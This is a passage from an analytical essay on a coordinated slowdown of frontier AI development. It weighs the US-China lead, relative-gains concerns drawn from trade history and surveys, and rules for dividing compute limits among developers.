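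Benchmark scores may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), training a model on another model's outputs may produce one that does well on particular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Leading developers also hold some models back, as Anthropic did in April when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A gap of three months is therefore probably near the low end of the plausible range.

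The gap in compute is much wider. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of the compute it counted at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one and thinks the gap is still widening. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

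Chinese developers can stay close with so little compute partly because they can copy. Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to keep up. It can invent better methods, but its richer rivals can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. It can reproduce the leaders' methods, as several laboratories did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, though the leaders can copy in return. It can also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leaders' models, and Epoch AI thinks this might reduce the compute needed severalfold. Epoch AI concludes that the three together probably don't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though it calls its evidence limited.

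Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, gives access to American chips as another part of the explanation. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from tighter rules, but the prosecution and the press reports do not rely on Anthropic's claims.

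The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on whether outside developers invent or copy. An outsider that invents could overtake the members once they slowed down enough, while one that copies could catch up but would then have nothing left to copy and would have to continue at its own pace. The outsiders of 2026 do some of both, so they would probably catch up faster than they would then pull ahead.

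Open-weight models create a further difficulty because nobody can recall them after release. They let a newcomer start only a few months behind the frontier, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Restricting them would be politically difficult. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Anthropic sees Chinese laboratories increasingly keeping their best models proprietary, which would reduce this problem but make their progress harder to observe.

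Amazon is a newcomer with close ties to the members. It supplies Anthropic with much of its compute but did not sign the White House accord, and it had released Ergo by 2 December, when Lambert (2026) discussed it in *Podcast #21*. Congress could bring Amazon into a slowdown by passing a law that covers every large American developer, but bringing in DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, would require China's agreement. Members might also share technology with potential entrants to discourage them from racing.

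Suppose all five leading American developers joined a slowdown and three Chinese developers stayed out. Three of each member's seven rivals would be outsiders. The benefit would have to be more than 1.4 times the cost at an r of 0.5, and more than 2.7 times at an r of 0.8. If the members minded each Chinese developer's gain only half as much as an American one's, because the Chinese developers were behind, the threshold at an r of 0.8 would fall to 2.1. If they minded it twice as much, because they feared the Chinese government, it would rise to 3.4. The case for an American slowdown without China therefore depends on both how many Chinese developers there are and how threatening the members consider them.

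### How long members can slow down before they lose the lead

Amodei's condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China limits how long a slowdown can last. If members run at a fraction s of their usual speed and outsiders progress at the members' usual speed, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months.

A lead of six months would last six months if the members stopped completely, a year if they continued at half speed, and two years at three-quarter speed. In each case, the members have given up six months of progress by the time the outsiders catch up, so a gentler slowdown only spreads the same delay over a longer period.

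By the estimates above, the members could give up between three and nine months of progress. The lead is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless it grows or China slows down too.

The steps under discussion at the end of 2026 are closer to the limit. By Lifland's estimates, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by an amount that fits within even a 93-day lead. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by more than a 93-day lead but less than a six-month one, so the choice of measurement could decide whether the proposal meets Amodei's own condition.

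Sacks thinks even a milder form of caution might be too much. In June he warned that the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation. When the chief executives endorsed pacing in September, he was among those who stressed that adversaries without the same qualms would catch up. In China, Berkowitz found no comparable wish to stop.

Sacks nevertheless dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, arguing that the two companies are the frontier and can simply agree not to build superintelligence. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks rejected their requests for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm their products cause.

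The slowdown Sacks proposed has one of the highest thresholds. With two of the five American developers as members, the benefit must exceed 1.75 times the cost at an r of 0.5, and four times the cost at an r of 0.8. OpenAI and Anthropic would also lose ground to Google and SpaceXAI before they lost their lead over China.

The cartel objection, that c may not be a cost at all, has more force. If a joint slowdown let the companies spend less on research and charge customers more, they might profit from it even if it made nobody safer. Outsiders limit this danger because customers could switch to them. A law that bound every serious competitor would remove the relative loss, but it would also remove that check.

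Others reply to Sacks that measuring the lead in months understates the American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China overall, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when both laboratories have equally capable AI, because a laboratory cannot split research perfectly into parallel tasks.

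If that is right, an American laboratory that had used up its lead could run its research at 53 per cent of full speed and still keep level with its Chinese counterpart. It could also keep selling its services, since Parrack's version of pacing slows research and lets deployment continue. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spent half a unit on research, the United States could match that and have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times what China would have left.

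Epoch AI found in April that the gap between American and Chinese laboratories had stayed roughly constant, though it should have widened quickly if the American ones had been improving their models 1.9 times as fast. Copying is a likely explanation, since it helps a laboratory catch up more than it helps it pull ahead. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have kept pace even if it would be much slower on its own. The compute advantage may protect American developers from falling far behind even if it does not preserve their present lead.

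Parrack considers the objection that a slowdown in the United States might also lead China to pool its compute in a single project. RAND estimates that China had 12 per cent of the world's compute in May 2025, while OpenAI used 11 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of that year. The dates and methods differ, but the figures suggest that a fully pooled Chinese project could roughly match OpenAI. American developers would then need to pool their own compute, or at least share research, to have much room to slow down.

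RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China's compute shortage restricts how widely it can deploy AI more than its ability to build a single strong model. If one such model were enough to do great damage, for example in a cyberattack, the nine-to-one ratio would be less reassuring.

Parrack also thinks slowing down could delay developers less than it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. Slowing down would also give laboratories time to improve their security. Without that improvement, a rival could steal the weights of a finished model and immediately erase the lead.

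Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares how much safety rules and chip exports would each reduce America's compute advantage over China. It equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. It estimates that the disclosure and testing laws then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training, and later rules perhaps another 1 per cent, which would reduce the advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. Large chip exports could reduce it to about twofold. The post also notes that Sacks opposed such safety laws while working to loosen export controls.

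The argument works well against the claim that any safety regulation would mean losing the race. It is less relevant to a speed limit, which would cost far more than 2 per cent. The importance of chips still applies, because the room to slow down that Parrack describes would largely disappear if Chinese laboratories could buy all the compute they wanted.

### Whether a longer lead would help a deal with China

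Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead before the most dangerous period. Its May 2026 essay describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the American government has closed the gaps in its export controls and curbed distillation by Chinese laboratories, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government has failed to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind and spreading quickly because they are cheap.

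Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China would therefore find it hard to replace smuggled and rented American chips, so better enforcement could make a large difference. The forecast that this would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months is more speculative. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap could widen if the compute gap does, but that China's prospects of catching up in chips improve over a longer period.

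Amodei's plan would also need a lead of that length if China never joined, because American developers could not otherwise give up a year or two of progress without falling behind. Anthropic's support for export controls is therefore more consistent with its support for a slowdown than it looks. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in the older essay Situational Awareness, similarly argued that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation.

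Anthropic argues that a large lead would also make an agreement with China more likely, because it would give the United States leverage. It fears that in a close race, companies would release models without adequate testing and governments would hesitate to regulate.

Suppose a joint slowdown would provide a safety benefit of 10 to each country, and both have an r of 0.5. If neither expects to gain an advantage without a deal, each values the slowdown at 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. Now suppose the United States expects its lead to grow without a deal, which would benefit it by 6 and harm China by 6. A slowdown that froze the gap would then benefit the United States by 4 and China by 16. China would strongly favor the deal, but the United States would value it at 4 − 0.5 × 16 = −4 and refuse.

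The United States and China could still agree on terms that let the American lead grow by half as much. The United States would gain 7 and China 13. After allowing for relative concern, the deal would be worth 0.5 to the United States and 9.5 to China. In this example, the expected lead gives the United States leverage, as Anthropic says, but also makes the United States the party that resists an even-handed deal.

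China might not accept those terms if it feared what the United States would do with the extra lead. As in Powell's model, a deal that leaves one side strong enough to attack with little loss to itself is worth little to the other, whatever the other gains at first. Anthropic's favourable scenario includes an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression, but Chinese leaders could see that advantage as a means of aggression. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained it. China might risk less careful development, step up espionage or pool its compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption behind such fears, that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins.

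Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line. It notes that China launched its main programmes to build its own chip industry years before the export controls, so the controls did not create that ambition. They may still have strengthened it, and an effort to lock in a two-year lead would probably strengthen it further.

China's willingness to make a deal also depends on how much danger it sees. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's view, China mostly doubts that superintelligence is coming and plans to stay one to two years behind and focus on applications such as robots and factories. If so, China sees little safety benefit in a slowdown, but it would also give up little by accepting a limit on frontier research. The blog adds that American safety measures could strengthen the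 position of Chinese officials and researchers who want similar measures in China.

Some cooperation has begun without a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took during President Xi's visit in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither side loses relative position by having a hotline, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a speed limit. But it suggests that the United States can pursue the easier agreements now, without waiting to see whether export controls produce a longer lead.

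An American lead over China probably makes a deal easier if it gives American developers time to test their models carefully, but harder if it is so long that the United States can ignore China's reaction, because China would have little reason to trust any promise of restraint. Nobody knows how many months separate these two lengths of lead, and the gap may change as AI takes over more of the research.

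## Checking the theory against history, surveys and experiments

Researchers have looked for relative concern in trade disputes, opinion surveys and laboratory games. Few of their cases involve rivals agreeing to restrain themselves, as developers would in a slowdown, but these studies are the best available evidence on how often people give up gains to hold back a rival.

Such a sacrifice can be hard to tell from ordinary bargaining. Suppose A refuses a deal that would give it 2 and B 8. A may mind B's gain, or it may expect B to offer 5 each next. The refusal is good evidence of relative concern only if A would still refuse without expecting a better offer. Cases where A accepts a loss to make B worse off are even stronger evidence.

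### Trade codes and industrial rivalry

The Tokyo Round of world trade talks ended in 1979 with a set of codes on non-tariff barriers, such as rules that reserve government orders for domestic suppliers. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco examined how the United States and the European Community carried out these codes. The codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked fairly well, while those on government purchasing, technical standards and subsidies led to lasting disputes. Grieco argued that the Europeans resisted where they expected American companies to gain more, and that fear of cheating could not explain why some codes worked better than others.

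Ordinary self-interest could explain much of this behaviour. A European government that bought its telephone equipment at home protected its suppliers' sales as well as their rank. The United States was the Community's main military ally, so it is unlikely that many Europeans feared American companies' profits would pay for an attack on them. If Europeans were concerned about their relative position, they were concerned more about economic standing than survival.

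Of these disputes, the one over technical standards is most like those AI developers might have. Under the White House accord, developers are to meet regularly to set safety standards, and a test that one company's models pass easily might delay another company's models for months. The Tokyo Round suggests that developers will argue hardest over the standards that affect their most valuable products. It can't show whether they would be acting out of rivalry or to protect their revenue.

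Michael Mastanduno looked for relative concern in American policy towards Japan in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991). By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's government was helping its companies take over one advanced industry after another. He studied three of those industries and found that officials or members of Congress worried about Japan's relative gains in each, but the government's response varied.

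| Industry | The worry | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | American technology would help Japan build a competing aerospace industry | Reopened the agreement, obtained about 40 per cent of production work for American companies, withheld some software and went ahead |
| Satellites | Protected government orders would build up Japanese manufacturers | Threatened trade sanctions in 1989, after which Japan opened much of its government market |
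| High-definition television | Japan would dominate both television sets and the chips inside them | Refused the large public support that the American industry wanted |

The aircraft was the FS-X, a fighter based on the American F-16. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995) is a history of the collaboration written for the US Air Force. Concern about Japan changed the terms of the deal but did not stop it. In satellites, American companies could expect more sales as well as weaker competitors if the Japanese market opened, so a government that cared only about absolute gains could have made the same threat. In television, the administration's dislike of industrial policy outweighed its concern about Japan.

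Japan never gained the feared lead in television because it had invested in an analogue system, which American companies soon made obsolete by developing a digital one. If the US government had spent heavily to match Japan, it might have backed the wrong technology. A developer that fights over a rival's gain in compute runs a similar risk, because new algorithms could later make that compute less valuable.

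Japan was an ally throughout, but Americans worried about it more as the Soviet threat receded. In May 1990, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the reasons for sharing defence technology with allies had become less valid. This fits Lieshout's point that parties facing a common enemy will tolerate a partner's larger gain. Developers who feared an AI catastrophe might likewise mind each other's gains less, and start minding them again if the danger seemed to pass.

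Public complaints about a rival are also a poor guide to policy. In each of Mastanduno's cases, the people who worried most about Japan had to persuade others with different priorities. DeepMind's leaders may face the same task inside Google. Americans were already anxious about Japan in the industries he studied, so concern about relative gains probably affected a smaller proportion of trade policy overall than these cases suggest.

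### Trade between military rivals

Countries that might go to war ought to care more about each other's gains than allies do. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined two such pairs: Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the United States and Japan before the Second. He found that relative gains from trade were not very important in either case. He also argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the role of relative gains by not separating policies meant to increase security from those meant to increase prosperity.

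When Germany built a fleet to challenge the Royal Navy, Britain built more battleships but kept its market open to German goods until 1914. The United States kept selling oil and scrap iron to Japan for years after Japan invaded China in 1937. It cut off scrap iron in 1940 and oil in 1941, as Japanese troops moved into Indochina. With these embargoes, the United States gave up sales to weaken a rival, but only once the rival was using the goods for conquest.

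Liberman also chose rivals, but that makes his finding more informative, because relative concern had a good chance of affecting trade between them and mostly did not. He attributes this partly to the number of great powers. When there are several, a country that stops trading with a rival can't expect to improve its security much and may make the rival more hostile.

A related reason is that a rival can often trade with someone else. Suppose A sells chips, and that if it refuses to sell to B, A loses 10 and B loses 20. The refusal is worth −10 + 20r to A, so A refuses if r is above 0.5. If B can make up three quarters of its loss by buying from others, it loses only 5. The refusal is then worth −10 + 5r, which is negative at any r up to 1. Google would therefore gain little by denying chips to Anthropic as long as Anthropic could buy them from Amazon or Nvidia instead. When chips are as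 scarce as they were in 2026, replacements are harder to find and a refusal hurts the rival more.

Even war does not reliably end trade between enemies. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, an analysis of seven pairs of countries since 1870, found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade, though it sometimes caused a temporary decline. With only seven pairs, the analysis could have missed a fairly large effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that enemies will always give up profitable trade to keep each other from profiting, and it makes SpaceXAI's decision to rent a data centre to Anthropic less surprising.

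Other evidence suggests that relative concern matters more. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that major powers in the twentieth century traded more with allies than with adversaries, and that the difference was larger when the world was divided into two blocs than when there were several great powers. Allies may also trade more for other reasons, such as similar political systems, so relative concern may not explain the whole difference. If the pattern carries over to AI, relative concern should be a bigger obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China than among five American companies.

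James Morrow's *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997) explains why gains from trade should rarely be dangerous, even between rivals. If a country's partner spends its gains on weapons, the country can use its own gains to buy more weapons too. The country needs to refuse the trade only if its partner could arm faster than the country could afford to match.

A simplified version of this argument gives a value for r, the weight a party puts on relative gains. Suppose trade brings A a gain of V and B a gain of W. If B spends a fraction f of its gain on weapons, A must spend the same amount to stay safe, which leaves A with V − fW. A therefore behaves like a party with r = f, even though it cares only about its own position. If f is 5 per cent, A accepts the trade unless B gains more than 20 times as much as A does.

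AI developers put much more than 5 per cent of their revenue into competing with each other. If B spent 60 per cent of its extra revenue on compute and A had to match it, A would refuse any deal from which B gained more than about 1.7 times as much as A. If the chips had sold out, A might be unable to match B at any price. A slowdown can also change competitive strength directly. If its terms gave B an extra unit of research compute, B would not have to buy it with its profits, and f would be close to 1. Developers would therefore probably mind an uneven slowdown more than the history of trade suggests.

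Morrow's argument also assumes that A has time to respond. It fails in the case Powell identified, where a stronger party can attack with little harm to itself before its rival catches up.

### How citizens judge unequal deals

Surveys can vary the terms of a deal while holding everything else constant, which historians cannot do. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that the weight people give to relative gains depends on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. He asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would give the United States small gains and its partner major ones. They were more willing to support an agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

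Military danger alone can't explain this, because Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads. But China and Japan were the countries that Americans tended to see as economic competitors. A similar survey by Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro varied both the partner's wealth and whether it was an ally or an enemy. Americans most favoured restricting trade when the United States did worse than a partner that was both rich and hostile. Developers may likewise be more bothered by the gains of a company that competes for their customers than by those of a company that is merely large.

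Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether Americans like a trade deal better when the other side loses. In December 2013 they described a possible trade policy to 2,350 people, who rated their support from 1 to 4. In one version, the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them. In the second, both gained jobs. In the third, the United States lost jobs and its partner gained them.

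Average support was almost the same in the two versions where the United States gained jobs, at 2.78 and 2.74, so r was close to 0 for the average American. But the average combined people with opposite preferences. Two months earlier, the researchers had measured each respondent's social dominance orientation, a tendency to favour hierarchy over equality between groups. Respondents below the median preferred both countries to gain, and those above it preferred the partner to lose.

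The half of the sample who thought trade helped other countries' workers at the expense of Americans also preferred the version in which the partner lost. Mutz and Kim describe that version as "far more attractive" to this group, but *How Much is One American Worth?*, by Mutz and Lee, uses the same American survey and describes the version in which both gain as only slightly less desirable to them. However strong the preference was, some of it may not have been concern about relative gains. Respondents believed that the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, although the descriptions gave it the same gain in both versions.

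The experiment is also a poor basis for estimating the value of r. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents opposed a policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. Someone who valued a foreign job at even a hundredth of an American one should have supported it. Support hardly changed with the number of jobs at stake, so respondents seem to have reacted to which country gained and which lost, and paid little attention to how many jobs were involved.

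Mutz and Lee repeated the experiment with 2,000 Canadians in 2016. Canadians preferred trade that benefited both countries, while Americans were indifferent to how their trading partner fared. About 27 per cent of Canadians saw trade as helping other countries at their own expense, compared with 50 per cent of Americans. Mutz and Lee attribute the difference to Americans' greater enthusiasm for competition, though the countries differ in many other ways. The difference is at least a reason not to assume that Chinese developers, whom none of these surveys covered, have the same r as American ones.

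In all these versions, the partner either gained or lost jobs, so none of them tested what happens when both sides gain and one gains more. Researchers ran that test online in August 2018, during the US-China trade war. They told some of their 1,733 American respondents that removing import limits would benefit both countries, and told others that both would benefit but the partner would gain significantly more. A separate group considered new import limits that would benefit Americans and hurt the partner, and some of them were also told that the partner's losses would exceed the American gains. The table shows how the extra information changed support on a seven-point scale.

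| Trading partner | Both gain, but the partner gains more | Americans gain, but the partner loses even more |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.71 | −0.57 |
| An unnamed country | −0.29 | −0.80 |

The middle column is good evidence of relative concern, especially towards China. The result for the unnamed country could more easily be due to chance. In the last column, respondents liked the policy less after learning that the partner would lose heavily, even when the partner was China. A person who simply wanted to widen the gap should have liked it more. Many respondents explained that they did not want to harm people abroad.

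This suggests a flaw in the formula V − rW, which treats a rival's loss as a benefit in the same way it treats a rival's gain as a harm. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A gained 1 by racing while B slowed down, and relative concern added 2r because B lost 2. If A disliked seeing B pull ahead but took no satisfaction in B's losses, that 2r would disappear. A would also take no comfort in B's losses once both went back to racing. It would then need a discount factor of only 0.5 to keep the agreement, the same as a party with an r of 0. People like this might refuse an uneven slowdown but be no more likely than anyone else to cheat on an even one.

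The respondents were ordinary citizens whose answers had no consequences for them, so this conclusion is less certain for executives with money and careers at stake. The surveys are more relevant to legislation. A politician who wanted Congress to ratify a slowdown with China would do better to show that the deal did not favor China than to promise that it would hurt China.

### Competitors in laboratories and companies

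Psychologists have a more exact way to measure social value orientation, their term for how people weigh others' outcomes. Participants choose how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. A typical question, from a test that Paul Van Lange and colleagues published in 1997, offers three divisions. The last three columns below show how much each division is worth to people with different values of r.

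| Points for self | Points for the other | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 80 | 520 | 480 | 440 |
| 540 | 280 | 680 | 540 | 400 |
| 480 | 480 | 720 | 480 | 240 |

A person who cares only about their own points takes 540. Giving up 60 points to leave the other person with 80 instead of 280 is worthwhile only if r is above 60/200, or 0.3. Psychologists call people who regularly make this choice competitors. People who choose 480 each have an r below −0.3 if they value the other person's points in themselves, though some may just like equal divisions.

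In a 2004 review of dozens of studies, Wing Au and Jessica Kwong found that only about 12 per cent of participants were competitors, while 38 per cent cared mainly about their own points and 46 per cent were cooperative. The participants were mostly students playing for small stakes. Also, most of the even-handed deals calculated earlier would fail only at an r well above 0.3.

But a slowdown needs the consent of every major developer, so the most competitive leader matters more than the average one. If each of five leaders had a 12 per cent chance of being a competitor, there would be a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.88⁵) that at least one of them was. If founders of AI companies were more competitive than students, and each had a 30 per cent chance, that would rise to 83 per cent. Boards and investors can restrain such a leader, and better terms can persuade one to agree, but negotiators should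 expect to meet at least one.

People also tend to compete more on behalf of a group than for themselves. Mutz and Lee cite experiments by Henri Tajfel and colleagues, who put people into groups on trivial grounds and let them divide rewards between the groups. Participants typically accepted less for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other. If such weak loyalties can have this effect, employees who have spent years trying to beat another laboratory may have a higher r at work than they do as individuals.

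In the 1960s David Messick and colleagues showed players in repeated games either their own running score or both players' scores, and the players who saw both competed more. AI companies constantly see how they compare with their rivals through benchmark results, revenue estimates and compute rankings. A slowdown agreement that published each member's compute every month would make cheating easier to spot but might also make members more jealous. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each member was within its limit.

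*Competitor Orientation* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1996) found a similar effect in business decisions. Participants chose between pricing strategies for a company. When they had information about a rival company's profits, more than 40 per cent were willing to give up some of their own company's profit to beat or harm the rival. This is much larger than the share of people classed as competitors in the psychological tests. The business setting may have led participants to think that beating the rival was their job.

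Armstrong and Collopy also used interviews from the 1950s in which executives of 20 large American corporations described their pricing goals. They compared those goals with the companies' returns on investment from 1938 to 1982. Companies that put more weight on market share tended to earn lower returns.

The finding fits the idea that some managers pursue share at their owners' expense, but 20 companies in different industries are too few to establish it. Companies in unprofitable industries may have talked more about market share because they had little profit to talk about. These companies were also in a different position from AI developers in 2026, when demand for AI was growing several-fold a year. An early lead in such a market could bring profit later, so a developer that seems to be giving up profit for share may only be postponing the profit.

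No published study appears to have measured how AI executives, their employees or the public weigh one developer's gains against another's. Such a study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could offer a developer's employees a choice between the two growth rules described earlier. The first would give their company 60 units of compute and its rival 50, and the second would give their company 50 and its rival 20. Anyone who chose the second would have an r above one third. Anonymous answers from several hundred employees would be more informative than their leaders' public statements.

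### When relative concern changed behaviour

Concern about relative gains affected decisions most clearly when a rival could quickly turn its gains into strength. The United States tolerated Japan's profits from trade for years but stopped selling it oil when the oil was fuelling a war. American export controls on AI chips follow similar reasoning, since the chips provide the capability that the United States wants to limit. This suggests that in agreements between AI companies, terms that assign compute or research capacity are the most likely to cause trouble. Companies should find it easier to share safety techniques, unless those techniques also make models more capable.

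It also mattered whether refusing a deal would hold the rival back. Britain could not have stopped Germany from selling its goods elsewhere, but the United States supplied most of Japan's oil. Similarly, a developer that vetoed a slowdown because a rival would gain too much from it would achieve nothing if the rival would grow just as fast in the race that followed.

Even then, the people who cared about the rival's gains needed the power to act on their concern. In the FS-X case, members of Congress could threaten the whole agreement, so the administration changed its terms. Supporters of a television programme needed public money from an administration that opposed industrial policy, and they failed. Concern about a rival's gains is therefore more likely to prevail when acting on it requires only a veto than when it requires a large expense. This makes a slowdown less likely, because any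 major developer can block it by refusing to sign.

Acting also often required little sacrifice. Participants in the psychological tests gave up 60 points out of 540 to hold a stranger back. Nobody in these studies had to choose between staying ahead of a rival and avoiding a catastrophe.

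## Dividing the slowdown among developers

Two developers can agree that AI is advancing too fast and still disagree about which of them should slow down more. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing would mean, and argues that different types of pacing have different politics. This is partly because each type would change developers' compute shares differently and so meet resistance from different companies.

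### Limits on how much compute each developer has

The simplest rule is a freeze, which would hold every developer at its present compute. On the December 2025 estimates, OpenAI would keep 28 per cent of the five leading developers' compute and SpaceXAI 10 per cent. Developers that expect to grow faster than the others would be the most likely to refuse, because they would give up the share they expected to gain. If developers knew a freeze was coming, they would rush to buy chips before it began.

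A common cap would let every developer grow to the same level. If the cap were 1.75 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI would have to stop growing almost at once, while SpaceXAI could nearly triple its compute. Once all five developers reached the cap, each would have 20 per cent of their combined compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would lose the most share, so they would probably refuse. A company could get around the cap by splitting in two or moving research to a nominally independent affiliate.

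Letting every developer grow at the same rate would preserve shares, as a freeze does, but would widen the absolute gaps. If all five doubled their compute, OpenAI's lead over SpaceXAI would grow from 1.1 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Small developers would lose the chance to catch up, and a newcomer with very little compute could hardly compete. Each developer would also want to exaggerate its starting figure, for example by counting chips it had not yet switched on.

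Under all three rules, the parties have to decide whose chips count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting these chips could raise OpenAI's compute by around 25 per cent, and OpenAI's published figures presumably leave them out. If a cloud partner's chips don't count, a developer at its limit could send more customers to the partner and use the freed chips for research.

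The effect of a limit also depends on the unit it is set in. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power roughly quadrupled each year because newer chips do more with the same electricity. A developer limited to a certain number of gigawatts could therefore keep increasing its computing power by replacing its old chips.

### The baseline problem

Whether a freeze is fair depends on what each developer would have had without it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated at the end of 2025, when OpenAI estimated its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, which gave OpenAI 58 per cent of the total. Without a freeze, OpenAI's share would rise to 62 per cent by the end of 2027 if forecasts of about 12 gigawatts for OpenAI and 7.5 for Anthropic are correct.

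A freeze at 58 per cent looks neutral compared with the shares at the time, but compared with the expected shares, it moves 4 percentage points from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI could object that it had already raised money for its expansion, and Anthropic could reply that planned compute should not count as existing compute.

The forecasts are also disputable because they combine OpenAI's own estimates with Epoch AI's reading of "low double-digit" gigawatts as perhaps 12. Kim reports that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6. If the two companies became equal and stayed equal, each would have 50 per cent without a deal. The same freeze would then give OpenAI 8 percentage points more than it would have without a deal, so Anthropic would be the one to object.

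The table compares four rules that would each limit the two companies to a combined 9.75 gigawatts at the end of 2027, half of their forecast total. The last two columns show how large a safety benefit each company would need to accept the rule, assuming that both have an r of 0.5, get the same safety benefit, and place the same value on a gigawatt.

| Rule | OpenAI (GW) | Anthropic (GW) | OpenAI's share | Benefit OpenAI needs (GW) | Benefit Anthropic needs (GW) |
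|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets half its forecast | 6.0 | 3.75 | 62% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Same growth rate | 5.6 | 4.1 | 58% | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| Same number of gigawatts added | 5.1 | 4.6 | 53% | 10.9 | None |
| Same cap | 4.9 | 4.9 | 50% | 11.6 | None |

Under the first rule, OpenAI gives up 6 gigawatts and Anthropic 3.75. If the safety benefit is b, OpenAI values the deal at (b − 6) − 0.5(b − 3.75), which is positive when b is above 8.25. Under the last two rules, Anthropic would sign even if the slowdown made nobody safer, because OpenAI would give up more than twice as much as Anthropic.

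OpenAI would prefer the rule based on forecasts, but that rule rewards whoever announces the biggest plans, and both OpenAI and Musk have announced enormous ones. Signed contracts for chips and electricity would be a better baseline because they are expensive to fake. The parties could also average present and expected shares, which would give OpenAI 60 per cent.

### Limits on use and capability

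An agreement could let developers hold as much compute as they liked but limit how much of it they used to make models more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That would leave 5 per cent for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen estimate that a looser cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

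Capping research at the same percentage of each company's compute would affect companies differently. If OpenAI used half of its compute for research at the end of 2025 and Anthropic used 60 per cent, OpenAI had 55 per cent of the pair's research compute. An equal percentage cap would raise this to 59 per cent, because Anthropic would have to cut its research compute by a larger proportion. A developer with few customers would also struggle to use 70 per cent of its chips to serve them. It might have to rent chips to a rival, as SpaceXAI already does, and would have good reason to refuse.

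A percentage cap also becomes less restrictive as developers grow. A developer that cut research from 60 to 15 per cent of its compute would initially have a quarter of its former research compute, but if its total compute quadrupled every year, it would be back to the original amount within a year. Every developer would therefore want to buy more chips. An absolute limit on research compute would prevent this, but the parties would have to argue about baselines again.

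Developers could evade limits on use by paying another company to generate training data, or by training on records of their customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) adds that a developer could do forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring effectively.

Developers that care about their rank might find it easier to take compute for safety research from what they use to serve customers. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), this does not delay new capabilities, but it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent if developers do most of the safety work early. That is within one point of the result for the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. These figures depend on assumptions about how well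 safety research works. Taking compute from customers would also cost OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of revenue.

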